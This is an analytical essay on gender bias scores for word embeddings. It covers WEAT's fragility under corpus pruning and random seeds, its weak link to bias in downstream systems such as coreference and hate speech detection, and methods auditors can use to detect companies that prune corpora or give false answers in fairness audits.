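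Gonen and Goldberg measured how much of this structure remained. They took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly male before debiasing and the 500 that had leaned most strongly female, and used an algorithm to sort their vectors into two clusters without any information about gender. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested whether it could predict which way 4,000 others had originally leaned. Finally, they correlated each word's original bias with the share of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours.

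| | Subtraction: before | after | GN-GloVe: standard GloVe | debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows. They also repeated the science and arts WEAT using men's and women's first names instead of words like "he" and "she", which the debiasing methods handle well. The association remained significant for both embeddings, with p-values of 0.0467 after subtraction and 0.0064 for GN-GloVe.

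Not all of the surviving gender information is prejudice. The most female words in one of the embeddings included "breastfeeding" and "bra", and an embedding that didn't separate these from "training camp" would be a poor one. A classifier that recovers gender from word vectors doesn't by itself treat anyone unfairly. Gonen and Goldberg are concerned about how a later system could use the information. A program that screens CVs could learn to favour words that men tend to use, even if none of those words is closer to "he" than to "she". In their terms, the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it.

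Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, examined where different kinds of bias lie in the vector space. They took the differences between the vectors of paired words, such as "he" minus "she", and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first direction accounted for about 48% of the variation, the first five for nearly 80%, and the first ten for over 93%.

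They then removed these directions from GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors. Direct bias, the average size of neutral words' components along a gender direction, fell almost to zero once they removed the leading direction. Removing any single direction had little effect on the WEAT score, which fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as they removed more directions. Each removal also disturbed the words' neighbourhoods further.

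The result for direct bias is nearly true by definition, because the leading direction is an estimate of the gender direction. The WEAT result is more informative, because WEAT averages over many gender words and so picks up differences in many directions. "Brother" and "sister", for example, don't differ in quite the same way as "his" and "hers". WEAT's denominator can't explain the pattern either, because Kresin and colleagues used the plain difference between the two groups' associations.

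### Editing the text instead of the vectors

Unlike subtracting a direction from trained vectors, deleting articles and retraining changes the co-occurrence counts that all the vectors are fitted to. It could therefore affect the clusters that vector editing leaves in place.

In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) tested this with a much larger edit. In a random half of a corpus's documents, they swapped gendered words such as "man" and "woman" and exchanged first names between the genders, using 2,500 pairs of names matched by how common and how gender-specific they were. After they retrained the embeddings, the words that had been most biased were much less clustered by gender. Across news text and Wikipedia, methods that swapped names as well as gendered words reduced cluster purity by 49% on average. None of the other methods they compared, including subtraction,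 broke up the clusters in this way.

On Wikipedia, the WEAT score for science and arts started at 1.51. Swapping words and names in half the documents lowered it only to 1.37, while subtracting two gender directions and making the paired names equally close to neutral words lowered it to −0.42. An analyst who chose between the methods by WEAT score would have picked the second, which left the clusters largely intact.

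No comparable test exists for the New York Times removals, but they also shifted the word2vec score and the words' positions along a gender axis. These shifts suggest that the removals really changed the embedding, though both were measured only on the bias test's 32 words. Gonen and Goldberg also found that positions along a gender axis can improve while words still cluster by gender.

Analogy accuracy may have stayed the same because removing the documents took out bias without affecting anything useful, or because it left nearly everything in place, including most of the stereotypes.

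### Embedding scores and working systems

The most direct way to tell whether an embedding has become less harmful is to build a system with it. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues did this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made many versions of the same embeddings, some less biased than the original and some more, and trained a complete system on each. They checked whether the WEAT score tracked the system's application bias, meaning its unequal performance for different groups.

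They changed the bias in two ways. One was to remove some of the sentences that matched or contradicted a stereotype, up to 5% of the corpus, and train again. The other was to adjust finished vectors by pulling chosen pairs of words together and pushing others apart. The embeddings came from word2vec and fastText, and the systems did two jobs:

- Coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. The test set, WinoBias, contains sentences like "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". The answer is the physician whether the pronoun is "he" or "she", so a system that does better with "he" is biased.
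- Hate speech detection on English and Spanish tweets. The researchers compared precision (the share of flagged tweets that really are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful tweets that the system flags) across the groups that the tweets were aimed at.

The WEAT score and the performance gap rose and fell together in only a few settings, so WEAT was not a good guide to the gap. For coreference, the correlation was moderate with word2vec and not significant with fastText. For English hate speech, there was no overall relationship. With recall, the correlation was moderately positive when the researchers adjusted the vectors and moderately negative when they removed sentences, the method closest to the New York Times experiment. For Spanish, neither gender bias nor bias against migrants correlated positively with WEAT overall.

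Even with unmodified embeddings, the bias score and the system's bias were only loosely connected. Trained on the same English tweets, the fastText system was 10 points more precise on hate speech aimed at men than on hate speech aimed at women, while the word2vec system was 4 points less precise on hate speech aimed at men. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise researchers to test applications for bias directly, though they still consider WEAT a good way to describe bias in human texts.

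*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) argues that the comparison was unfair to WEAT, because the WEAT word lists covered science, mathematics, careers, arts and family, whereas WinoBias is about occupations such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings and built a new WEAT for each task from words in that task's data. The table gives the range of rank correlations between the WEAT score and the gender gap in performance, across both algorithms and three measures of performance.

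| Words used in the WEAT | Coreference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from the task's own data | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Science and arts | −0.21 to 0.07 | −0.25 to 0.23 |

With matching words, WEAT predicted the coreference gap well. It still predicted poorly for hate speech, perhaps because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful, so the result depends less on the vectors of individual words.

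The study's design probably contributed to the high correlations. Katô and Miyao tested the WinoBias words on embeddings they had modified using an expanded list of those same words, so a single edit changed both the score and the system's behaviour. For the science and arts words, the edits had targeted science, arts, careers and family, and they changed the WEAT score but had no consistent effect on how the system handled physicians and secretaries. The New York Times removals were of this second kind, so they give little reason to expect fairer treatment of people in other occupations.

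Embeddings with a WEAT score of zero on the WinoBias words still produced a biased system, with a gap of around 0.1 in F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1). Katô and Miyao warn against using WEAT in place of the coreference test because it could understate the bias.

Research on language models also suggests that bias measures disagree partly because they test different content. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a score of a model's internal bias correlated strongly with its behaviour when researchers computed it on one dataset, but hardly at all (r² = 0.025) when they used another. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) found that two popular benchmarks of gender stereotypes ranked models quite differently, with a correlation of 0.325. Correcting faulty sentences and balancing the kinds of stereotype in each benchmark raised the correlation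 to 0.667. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measure for pretrained models and for the tasks people prompt them to do, and found that bias does carry over from the models to the tasks.

### Swapping pronouns in a language model's training text

The studies of embeddings don't show whether a targeted edit to training text can make a modern system behave less stereotypically. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested this on OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers publish the training data, the order in which the model saw it, and copies of the model saved partway through training. With these, a researcher can load a saved copy, change the next batch of documents, and repeat that part of the training.

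They asked two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, which person the pronoun referred to in each WinoBias sentence. They selected the sentence pairs that a model answered correctly with the stereotyped pronoun and incorrectly with the other one. Then, in every document in the batch that mentioned one of the occupations involved, they changed all pronouns of the stereotyped gender to the other gender. For example, in a document that mentioned an occupation held mostly by men, every "he" became "she".

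| Bias targeted | Model | Sentence pairs | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards men | 1 billion | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| Towards men | 7 billion | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| Towards women | 1 billion | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Towards women | 7 billion | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

(Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads.)

The accuracy gap between stereotyped and non-stereotyped sentences shrank in all four cases. The smaller model started with the larger gap and had the larger reduction. The paper plots the reductions but does not give their numerical values. One of the tests has only 18 pairs, so a single pair changes its accuracy by more than 5 points.

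Choosing sentences that a model has just got wrong can make an edit to the training documents seem to work when it hasn't, because some of the errors will disappear by chance when the model is retrained. Nadkarni and colleagues therefore retrained three times on the original batch and three times on the edited one. Repeated runs gave different results even with the same starting point and the same documents in the same order, which the researchers attributed to how training is spread across processors.

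The swaps reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it, and the researchers say that their edits don't target its only cause. The edits changed one short stretch of training, 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger, so what the models had learned from earlier batches remained. The search for documents was also crude, because it required a pronoun and an occupation to appear in the same document but not to refer to the same person.

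The same paper's experiments on facts show more clearly how much such edits can miss. To stop a model from learning that Paris is the capital of France, for example, the researchers replaced the documents in the batch that mentioned both names. Accuracy on the targeted facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. The researchers suppressed the learning completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name, up to 44% of the batch.

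### How the two experiments compare

| | New York Times removal | Pronoun swap |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | delete 1,000 articles | change pronouns, keep the documents |
| Share of documents | 0.07% of the corpus | 4.5% to 12.1% of one batch |
| How researchers chose them | estimated effect on the score | mention of an occupation and a pronoun |
| Retraining | from the beginning | 150 or 500 steps from a saved copy |
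| Measure | cosines between 32 words | answers to questions about sentences |
| Result | the score changes sign | the gap shrinks |

The pronoun swaps affected roughly 60 to 170 times as large a share of the documents as the removals did, but achieved less. The experiments differ in too many ways to show that behaviour is harder to change than a WEAT score. Brunet and colleagues picked articles for their estimated effect, which is far more efficient than picking every document that mentions an occupation. They also retrained on the whole corpus, while Nadkarni and colleagues left all the earlier training in place. In addition, a WEAT score can change sign when cosines shift by a few hundredths, but a model's answer changes only when a different option becomes the most likely.

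The pronoun swap is nevertheless better evidence that the system became less biased, because it changed the system's answers to questions about people in the occupations it targeted. But the swap also falsifies the text. An article about a male engineer keeps his name but calls him "she" throughout, whereas deletion leaves the remaining articles unchanged.

With modest effort, a researcher could extend the New York Times experiment by training the same coreference system on embeddings from before and after the removal of the 1,000 articles. The researcher could then compare the system's errors on sentences about male and female scientists and artists. A smaller gap between errors on men and women after the removal would suggest that it made the system less biased, at least for those occupations. If the gap stayed the same while the WEAT score changed sign, the removal would have changed the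 score but not how the system treats people.

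## What an auditor can conclude from an embedding bias score

An auditor who can't test a working system may have only a WEAT score and a claim based on it. The New York Times removals limit what the auditor can infer from the score about the text the vectors were trained on and the people who prepared that text. The score is still an exact measurement of the finished vectors.

### "This embedding is not biased"

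A score near zero supports only the claim that the two target groups have about the same average association on the words tested, which are a tiny part of the vocabulary.

After Brunet and colleagues removed the 10,000 articles that most raised the bias score, a word2vec embedding trained on the remaining articles scored 0.11, which an auditor could easily have called neutral. A GloVe embedding trained on the same articles scored −1.27.

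A high score is stronger evidence than a low one. If the score stays well above zero across seeds, the vectors have the association, whatever its cause. A score near zero may only mean that opposite associations cancel out, or that someone chose the documents to produce it.

### "This corpus is biased"

The average score of 1.14 is evidence that GloVe learned a male lean for science, relative to arts, from the New York Times corpus as a whole. It doesn't show that the newspaper's typical coverage has this lean, since removing a particular 0.07% of the articles reverses the score's sign.

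The negative score describes the newspaper no better than the positive one, because Brunet and colleagues chose to remove only articles that raised the score. An auditor should therefore report both the score for the full corpus, here 1.14, and the smallest number of articles whose removal is known to reverse it, here 1,000.

### "Our new version is less biased"

This claim compares two scores that both vary by chance. If each version's score varies between seeds as much as the New York Times embeddings' score did, two single runs can differ by 0.34 with no change to the text. With ten runs of each version, a difference of about 0.12 between the average scores would be significant at the 5% level. A company could also train many embeddings on one corpus and release the one with the lowest score. The lowest score in 20 runs would be about 0.91 on average, compared with an average of 1.14 over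 all runs.

Even a large and statistically significant difference in bias scores can depend on the geometry of the vectors. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) audited six public and custom-trained embedding models of the kind that match candidates to jobs. One test used 99,000 real biographies from 28 professions to measure how similar the vectors of men's and women's biographies were within each profession. Higher similarity counted as less bias. The original model scored 0.776. After knowledge distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, the score was 0.599, a highly significant difference (p < 10⁻⁸).

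But when Yadav centred the vectors or removed their main directions of variation, the difference became unstable and sometimes changed sign. Yadav therefore doesn't treat the difference as conclusive without support from a second test. An earlier version of the analysis had treated up to 290 million pairs of biographies as independent observations, which gave a p-value of almost zero for a trivial difference of 0.0046. The same mistake is possible in a WEAT comparison, since adding word pairs doesn't add training runs.

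Testing a system's behavior instead of its vectors doesn't fully solve the problem of comparing systems. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten such tests for occupational gender bias on ten large language models. Eight tests detected bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no more than random rankings would. Their agreement was 0.07 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings (p = 0.83). With so few models, the study can rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement. If a company reports an improvement on one test, an auditor therefore can't assume that it would also improve on the others.

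### Who could have changed the corpus

The vectors don't show why a document is missing, so an auditor has to look elsewhere for evidence. The table lists the evidence each kind of change should leave, but no study cited here has tested how reliably auditors can find it.

| Who changed the corpus | What they could do | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Its owner | delete or add any document before training | differences from an independent copy of the archive, internal logs |
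| An outside contributor | add text to a public source | the text itself, the account and date in an edit history |
| Nobody on purpose | filter a topic, drop duplicates, lose a licence | a written rule that gives the same exclusions when someone reruns it |

A deletion by the corpus owner is the hardest to notice because the corpus no longer contains the evidence. If an independent archive exists, the auditor can list the missing articles and estimate their joint effect on the score. Removing 10,000 random New York Times articles made no significant difference to the score, so if excluding 1,000 articles shifts it by more than 1.1, they are very unlikely to have been chosen at random.

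A pattern in the excluded documents could still be innocent, because a topic filter removes similar articles together. Rerunning the company's stated rule on the archive would help to show whether the filter produced the pattern. If the company says that it dropped all obituaries, but the corpus still contains hundreds of them and lacks mainly those of male astronomers, the rule doesn't explain the exclusions.

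Documents that an outsider adds remain in the training text, so an auditor can look for them if the owner has kept a copy. If the count of a rare test word rises suddenly between two versions of the corpus, the auditor has reason to read the new documents that contain it. News events can also cause such a rise, as they did for "covid".

### Why unchanged analogy accuracy is no reassurance

Analogy tests are still a common check after debiasing. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias* (2026) uses one and treats a higher score as a sign that debiasing has preserved the words' meanings. This is a sensible way to check whether an embedding is still useful, but it can't rule out that someone selectively edited the corpus.

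Removing 0.07% of a corpus lowers the logarithm of a typical co-occurrence count by about 0.0007, far too little to change the answer to most analogy questions. The same removal can take away a large share of a rare word's counts, but an analogy test averages over thousands of words whose vectors hardly change. An auditor should therefore expect good analogy accuracy whether or not someone has pruned the corpus.

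### Seven checks

The checks below detect different problems, and the table shows how far researchers have tried each of them on the New York Times score.

| Check | What it can detect | New York Times result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed record of the corpus and its exclusions | undeclared additions and deletions | none made | proposal for embeddings, partly tested for language models |
| Retraining with several seeds | chance differences, a falsely declared corpus | 1.14 ± 0.124 over ten runs | tested |
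| Test words not disclosed beforehand | edits aimed at a known word list | not tried | proposal |
| Frequency of each test word | words that a few documents can move | "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest | tested |
| A second measure and algorithm | changes confined to one formula or model | both moved in the same direction | tested |
| Smallest known reversing set | dependence on a few documents | at most 1,000 articles | tested |
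| Test of the working system | unequal treatment of people | not tried | tested on other embeddings |

The record would contain a hash of every document, a fingerprint that changes completely if a single character changes. The company would have to deposit the record before anyone computes a bias score. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a similar record for language models that also covers the data sources, the code that prepared the text and the rules for what to include. An auditor could then check the exclusions against those rules.

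A record is useful only if the company trained on the documents it lists. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed ways to check this for language models, using copies of the model saved during training. Their main test works because a model briefly predicts text better just after training on it. The test distinguished honest training from runs that secretly skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a stretch of data. Their new tests add only about 1.3% to the cost of training.

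The New York Times removal was about 70 times smaller than the smallest of those omissions. Choi and colleagues say that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a difference of a few data points. The alternative is to repeat the whole training run, which they consider far too expensive for large models. Repeating the run is practical for GloVe, since ten runs would take less than seven hours at the speed Vallebueno and colleagues report.

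Suppose a company submits an embedding with a negative science and arts score and says it trained on the full New York Times corpus. The auditor retrains ten times on that corpus and gets an average score of 1.14. Given the seed variation Brunet and colleagues measured, an embedding trained on the full corpus should score within about 0.3 of that average, so the company's claim is almost certainly false. The check would miss a smaller removal of documents that lowered the score by 0.2.

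If the company instead truthfully names the pruned corpus as its training data, an auditor who retrains on that corpus will confirm the score. The auditor could find the missing articles only by comparing the corpus with the newspaper's archive.

The auditor should choose the seeds for these runs. Choi and colleagues compute the seed from the fingerprints of the training data, so a company can't pick a convenient one afterward. But their formula also includes a number that the company chooses freely, so that it can run several experiments. The record would have to fix that number too, or the company could select the run with the most favorable score.

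An auditor could detect a repair that changes the score only for the published word list by testing words that have not been disclosed. After the company has deposited its record, the auditor could draw new science words, such as "biology" and "laboratory", from a large pool. The choice of words affects the score even if nobody has manipulated the embedding, so the auditor would need to score the same words in embeddings trained on the unpruned corpus for comparison.

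Checking the score with a second measure or algorithm would not have revealed the removal of the New York Times documents, because the removal changed the word vectors themselves. These checks test whether a change in the score appears with more than one formula.

A smallest known reversing set can show that a score is fragile, but not whether anyone has already removed documents.

### Research on audits that resist manipulation

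A related problem is that a company under audit may give the auditor different answers from those its users get. Recent research on this problem studies classifiers, including language models used as classifiers, that make decisions such as whether to flag a comment. Most of it measures demographic parity, the difference between the rates at which two groups receive a positive decision.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that a company needs only two false answers to hide a gap of one percentage point in a balanced audit of 400 cases. To prevent this, they hide the audit cases in a longer list. The company must answer the whole list and commit to its answers. The auditor then looks up a random part of the answers with private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that keeps the company from learning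 which entries the auditor reads.

The auditor also includes some check items whose true answers are already known from another source. If the company changes m of n answers, and the auditor has k check items that each go unrecognised with probability q, the chance of catching at least one change is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

Godinot and colleagues applied this formula to real datasets, assuming that a company wants to hide half of its gap. These are the calculated detection rates with 50 check items:

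| Dataset and groups | Ordinary audit | Hidden audit cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS), race | 68% | 90% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), gender | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, gender | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech (HateDay), language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The rates are low for hate speech because the gap was small and one group made up only 8% of the cases, so hiding the gap took few changes.

The improvement may be smaller than the table suggests. For race in the COMPAS data, the company changes 39 of 1,389 answers in the ordinary audit and 156 of 2,778 in the hidden one. It changes a larger share in the hidden audit because it doesn't know which cases the auditor will read, so it removes the entire gap to be safe. With only 78 changes, it would pass about half the time, and the detection rate would be 68%, the same as in the ordinary audit. By a rough calculation, about 95 changes would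 give it the 80% chance of passing that the researchers assume, and the detection rate would be about 75%.

An auditor can also guard against manipulation by comparing the company's answers with a source the company doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that without such a source, an auditor can't detect false answers that meet the fairness limit. The second source can be imperfect. In a test on census data, the auditor guessed people's gender from their names with 94.2% accuracy, and detected manipulation 70% of the time with 127 cross-checks among 750 queries. At that accuracy, an honest company would still produce about seven mismatches in 127 checks. The auditor therefore needs to learn the normal error rate from somewhere other than the company,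 which could overstate it to hide its changes.

Auditors may be dishonest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which several auditors query a model with their own private cases and share only the counts. Each auditor gives less weight to others whose reports are inconsistent with their own earlier ones. Very unfair and moderately unfair models never passed, even when 19 of 39 auditors were dishonest. A model only slightly over the limit passed in up to 20% of trials. The method reduced the average error by up to 78% compared with no defence, but it assumes that dishonest auditors don't coordinate.

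No finite audit can cover everything. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, consider a company that changes its model after passing but keeps the audited answers the same. If N is the number of cases whose answers the company could change to widen the gap, B the number the auditor can check, and s the size of the larger group, then the company can always widen the gap by at least

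$$\frac{N - B}{s}$$

If a model accepts half of each of two groups of 500 people, the company could widen the gap in acceptance rates by rejecting the 250 accepted people in one group and accepting the 250 rejected people in the other, so N is 500. If the auditor checks 100 cases, the gap can still grow from zero to 80 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the company can change any unchecked answer. Verma and colleagues found smaller changes with real classifiers.

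### What carries over to embeddings

The detection rates don't apply to a pruned corpus, because they measure how often an audit catches false yes-or-no answers. The owner of a pruned corpus doesn't need to falsify anything, since every vector it hands over really came from training. Hiding the questions therefore doesn't reveal the pruning, though it does make pruning for a particular word list harder.

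*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) offers some support for keeping test words secret, though WEAT's standard word lists have been public for years. The paper proposes that auditors detect manipulation by comparing a company's answers with those they would expect from a model doing the same task. Verma and colleagues note that this can work when the auditor's expectations are private but remains vulnerable when they are public.

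A company can commit to its answers in advance more easily with a static embedding than with a classifier. A classifier can receive endless inputs, so the list of cases may not represent how people use it. An embedding is a finite table, which would take up about 170 megabytes for the New York Times vectors, so the company could deposit a fingerprint of the entire file and the auditor could later check that the product uses the same vectors.

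An auditor could retrain the embeddings to get an independent figure for how much the score varies between random seeds. A company that supplied this figure could exaggerate it to make a suspicious score look normal.

If the corpus is confidential, the auditor may not be able to retrain the embedding. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a company commits to its training data and model and proves cryptographically that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can then request calculations on the data without seeing it, and these could include a bias score or a document's differential bias. But the survey notes that proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving what it outputs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists a related task, verifying that a model was not trained on particular data, as a direction for future research.

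### Laws and audit practice

Guey and colleagues describe regulation as aimed at a system's outputs. They name two laws that require checks for bias in hiring systems: the EU AI Act, which treats recruitment systems as high-risk, and New York City's Local Law 144, which requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also draw on regulation, taking their fairness limit from a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rule that one group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the other's.

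None of the audit research described here mentions a law, standard or official audit procedure that relies on an embedding bias score. These papers don't survey legal texts or standards, so one may still exist.

Yadav, who works at the recruitment company Randstad, says companies often improvise bias audits of embeddings, calculating a single average similarity per model with no estimate of uncertainty. Yadav rejected WEAT for hiring models because its short word lists are a poor substitute for the CVs and job descriptions those models process.

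### Keeping the score for research and dropping it from audits

In research, a bias score takes little computation, and others can repeat the calculation if the text is available. Researchers can also trace the score to particular documents, which is how they found the obituaries and hormone studies. Such tests are still being developed. Ono and colleagues point to a 2024 version that measures bias at several levels instead of giving only an overall score, and *POLAR* (2026) adapts the method to compare individual social media users. Researchers can still use a fragile score in these ways, as long as they report its fragility.

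A company under audit benefits from a low score, and it may control the corpus and already know the test words. A lower score is also often weak evidence of how a system treats people. I would not let any company pass or fail an audit on an embedding score, even if it had completed all the other checks.

The best argument for keeping the score in audits is that some systems use vectors directly. Yadav points out that a recruitment system may rank candidates by how similar their vectors are to a job description's vector, so an association in the vectors can affect the ranking before anyone makes a decision. But an auditor can test the ranking directly, for example by submitting CVs that are identical except for a man's or woman's name. An embedding score could help the auditor choose which occupations to test first.
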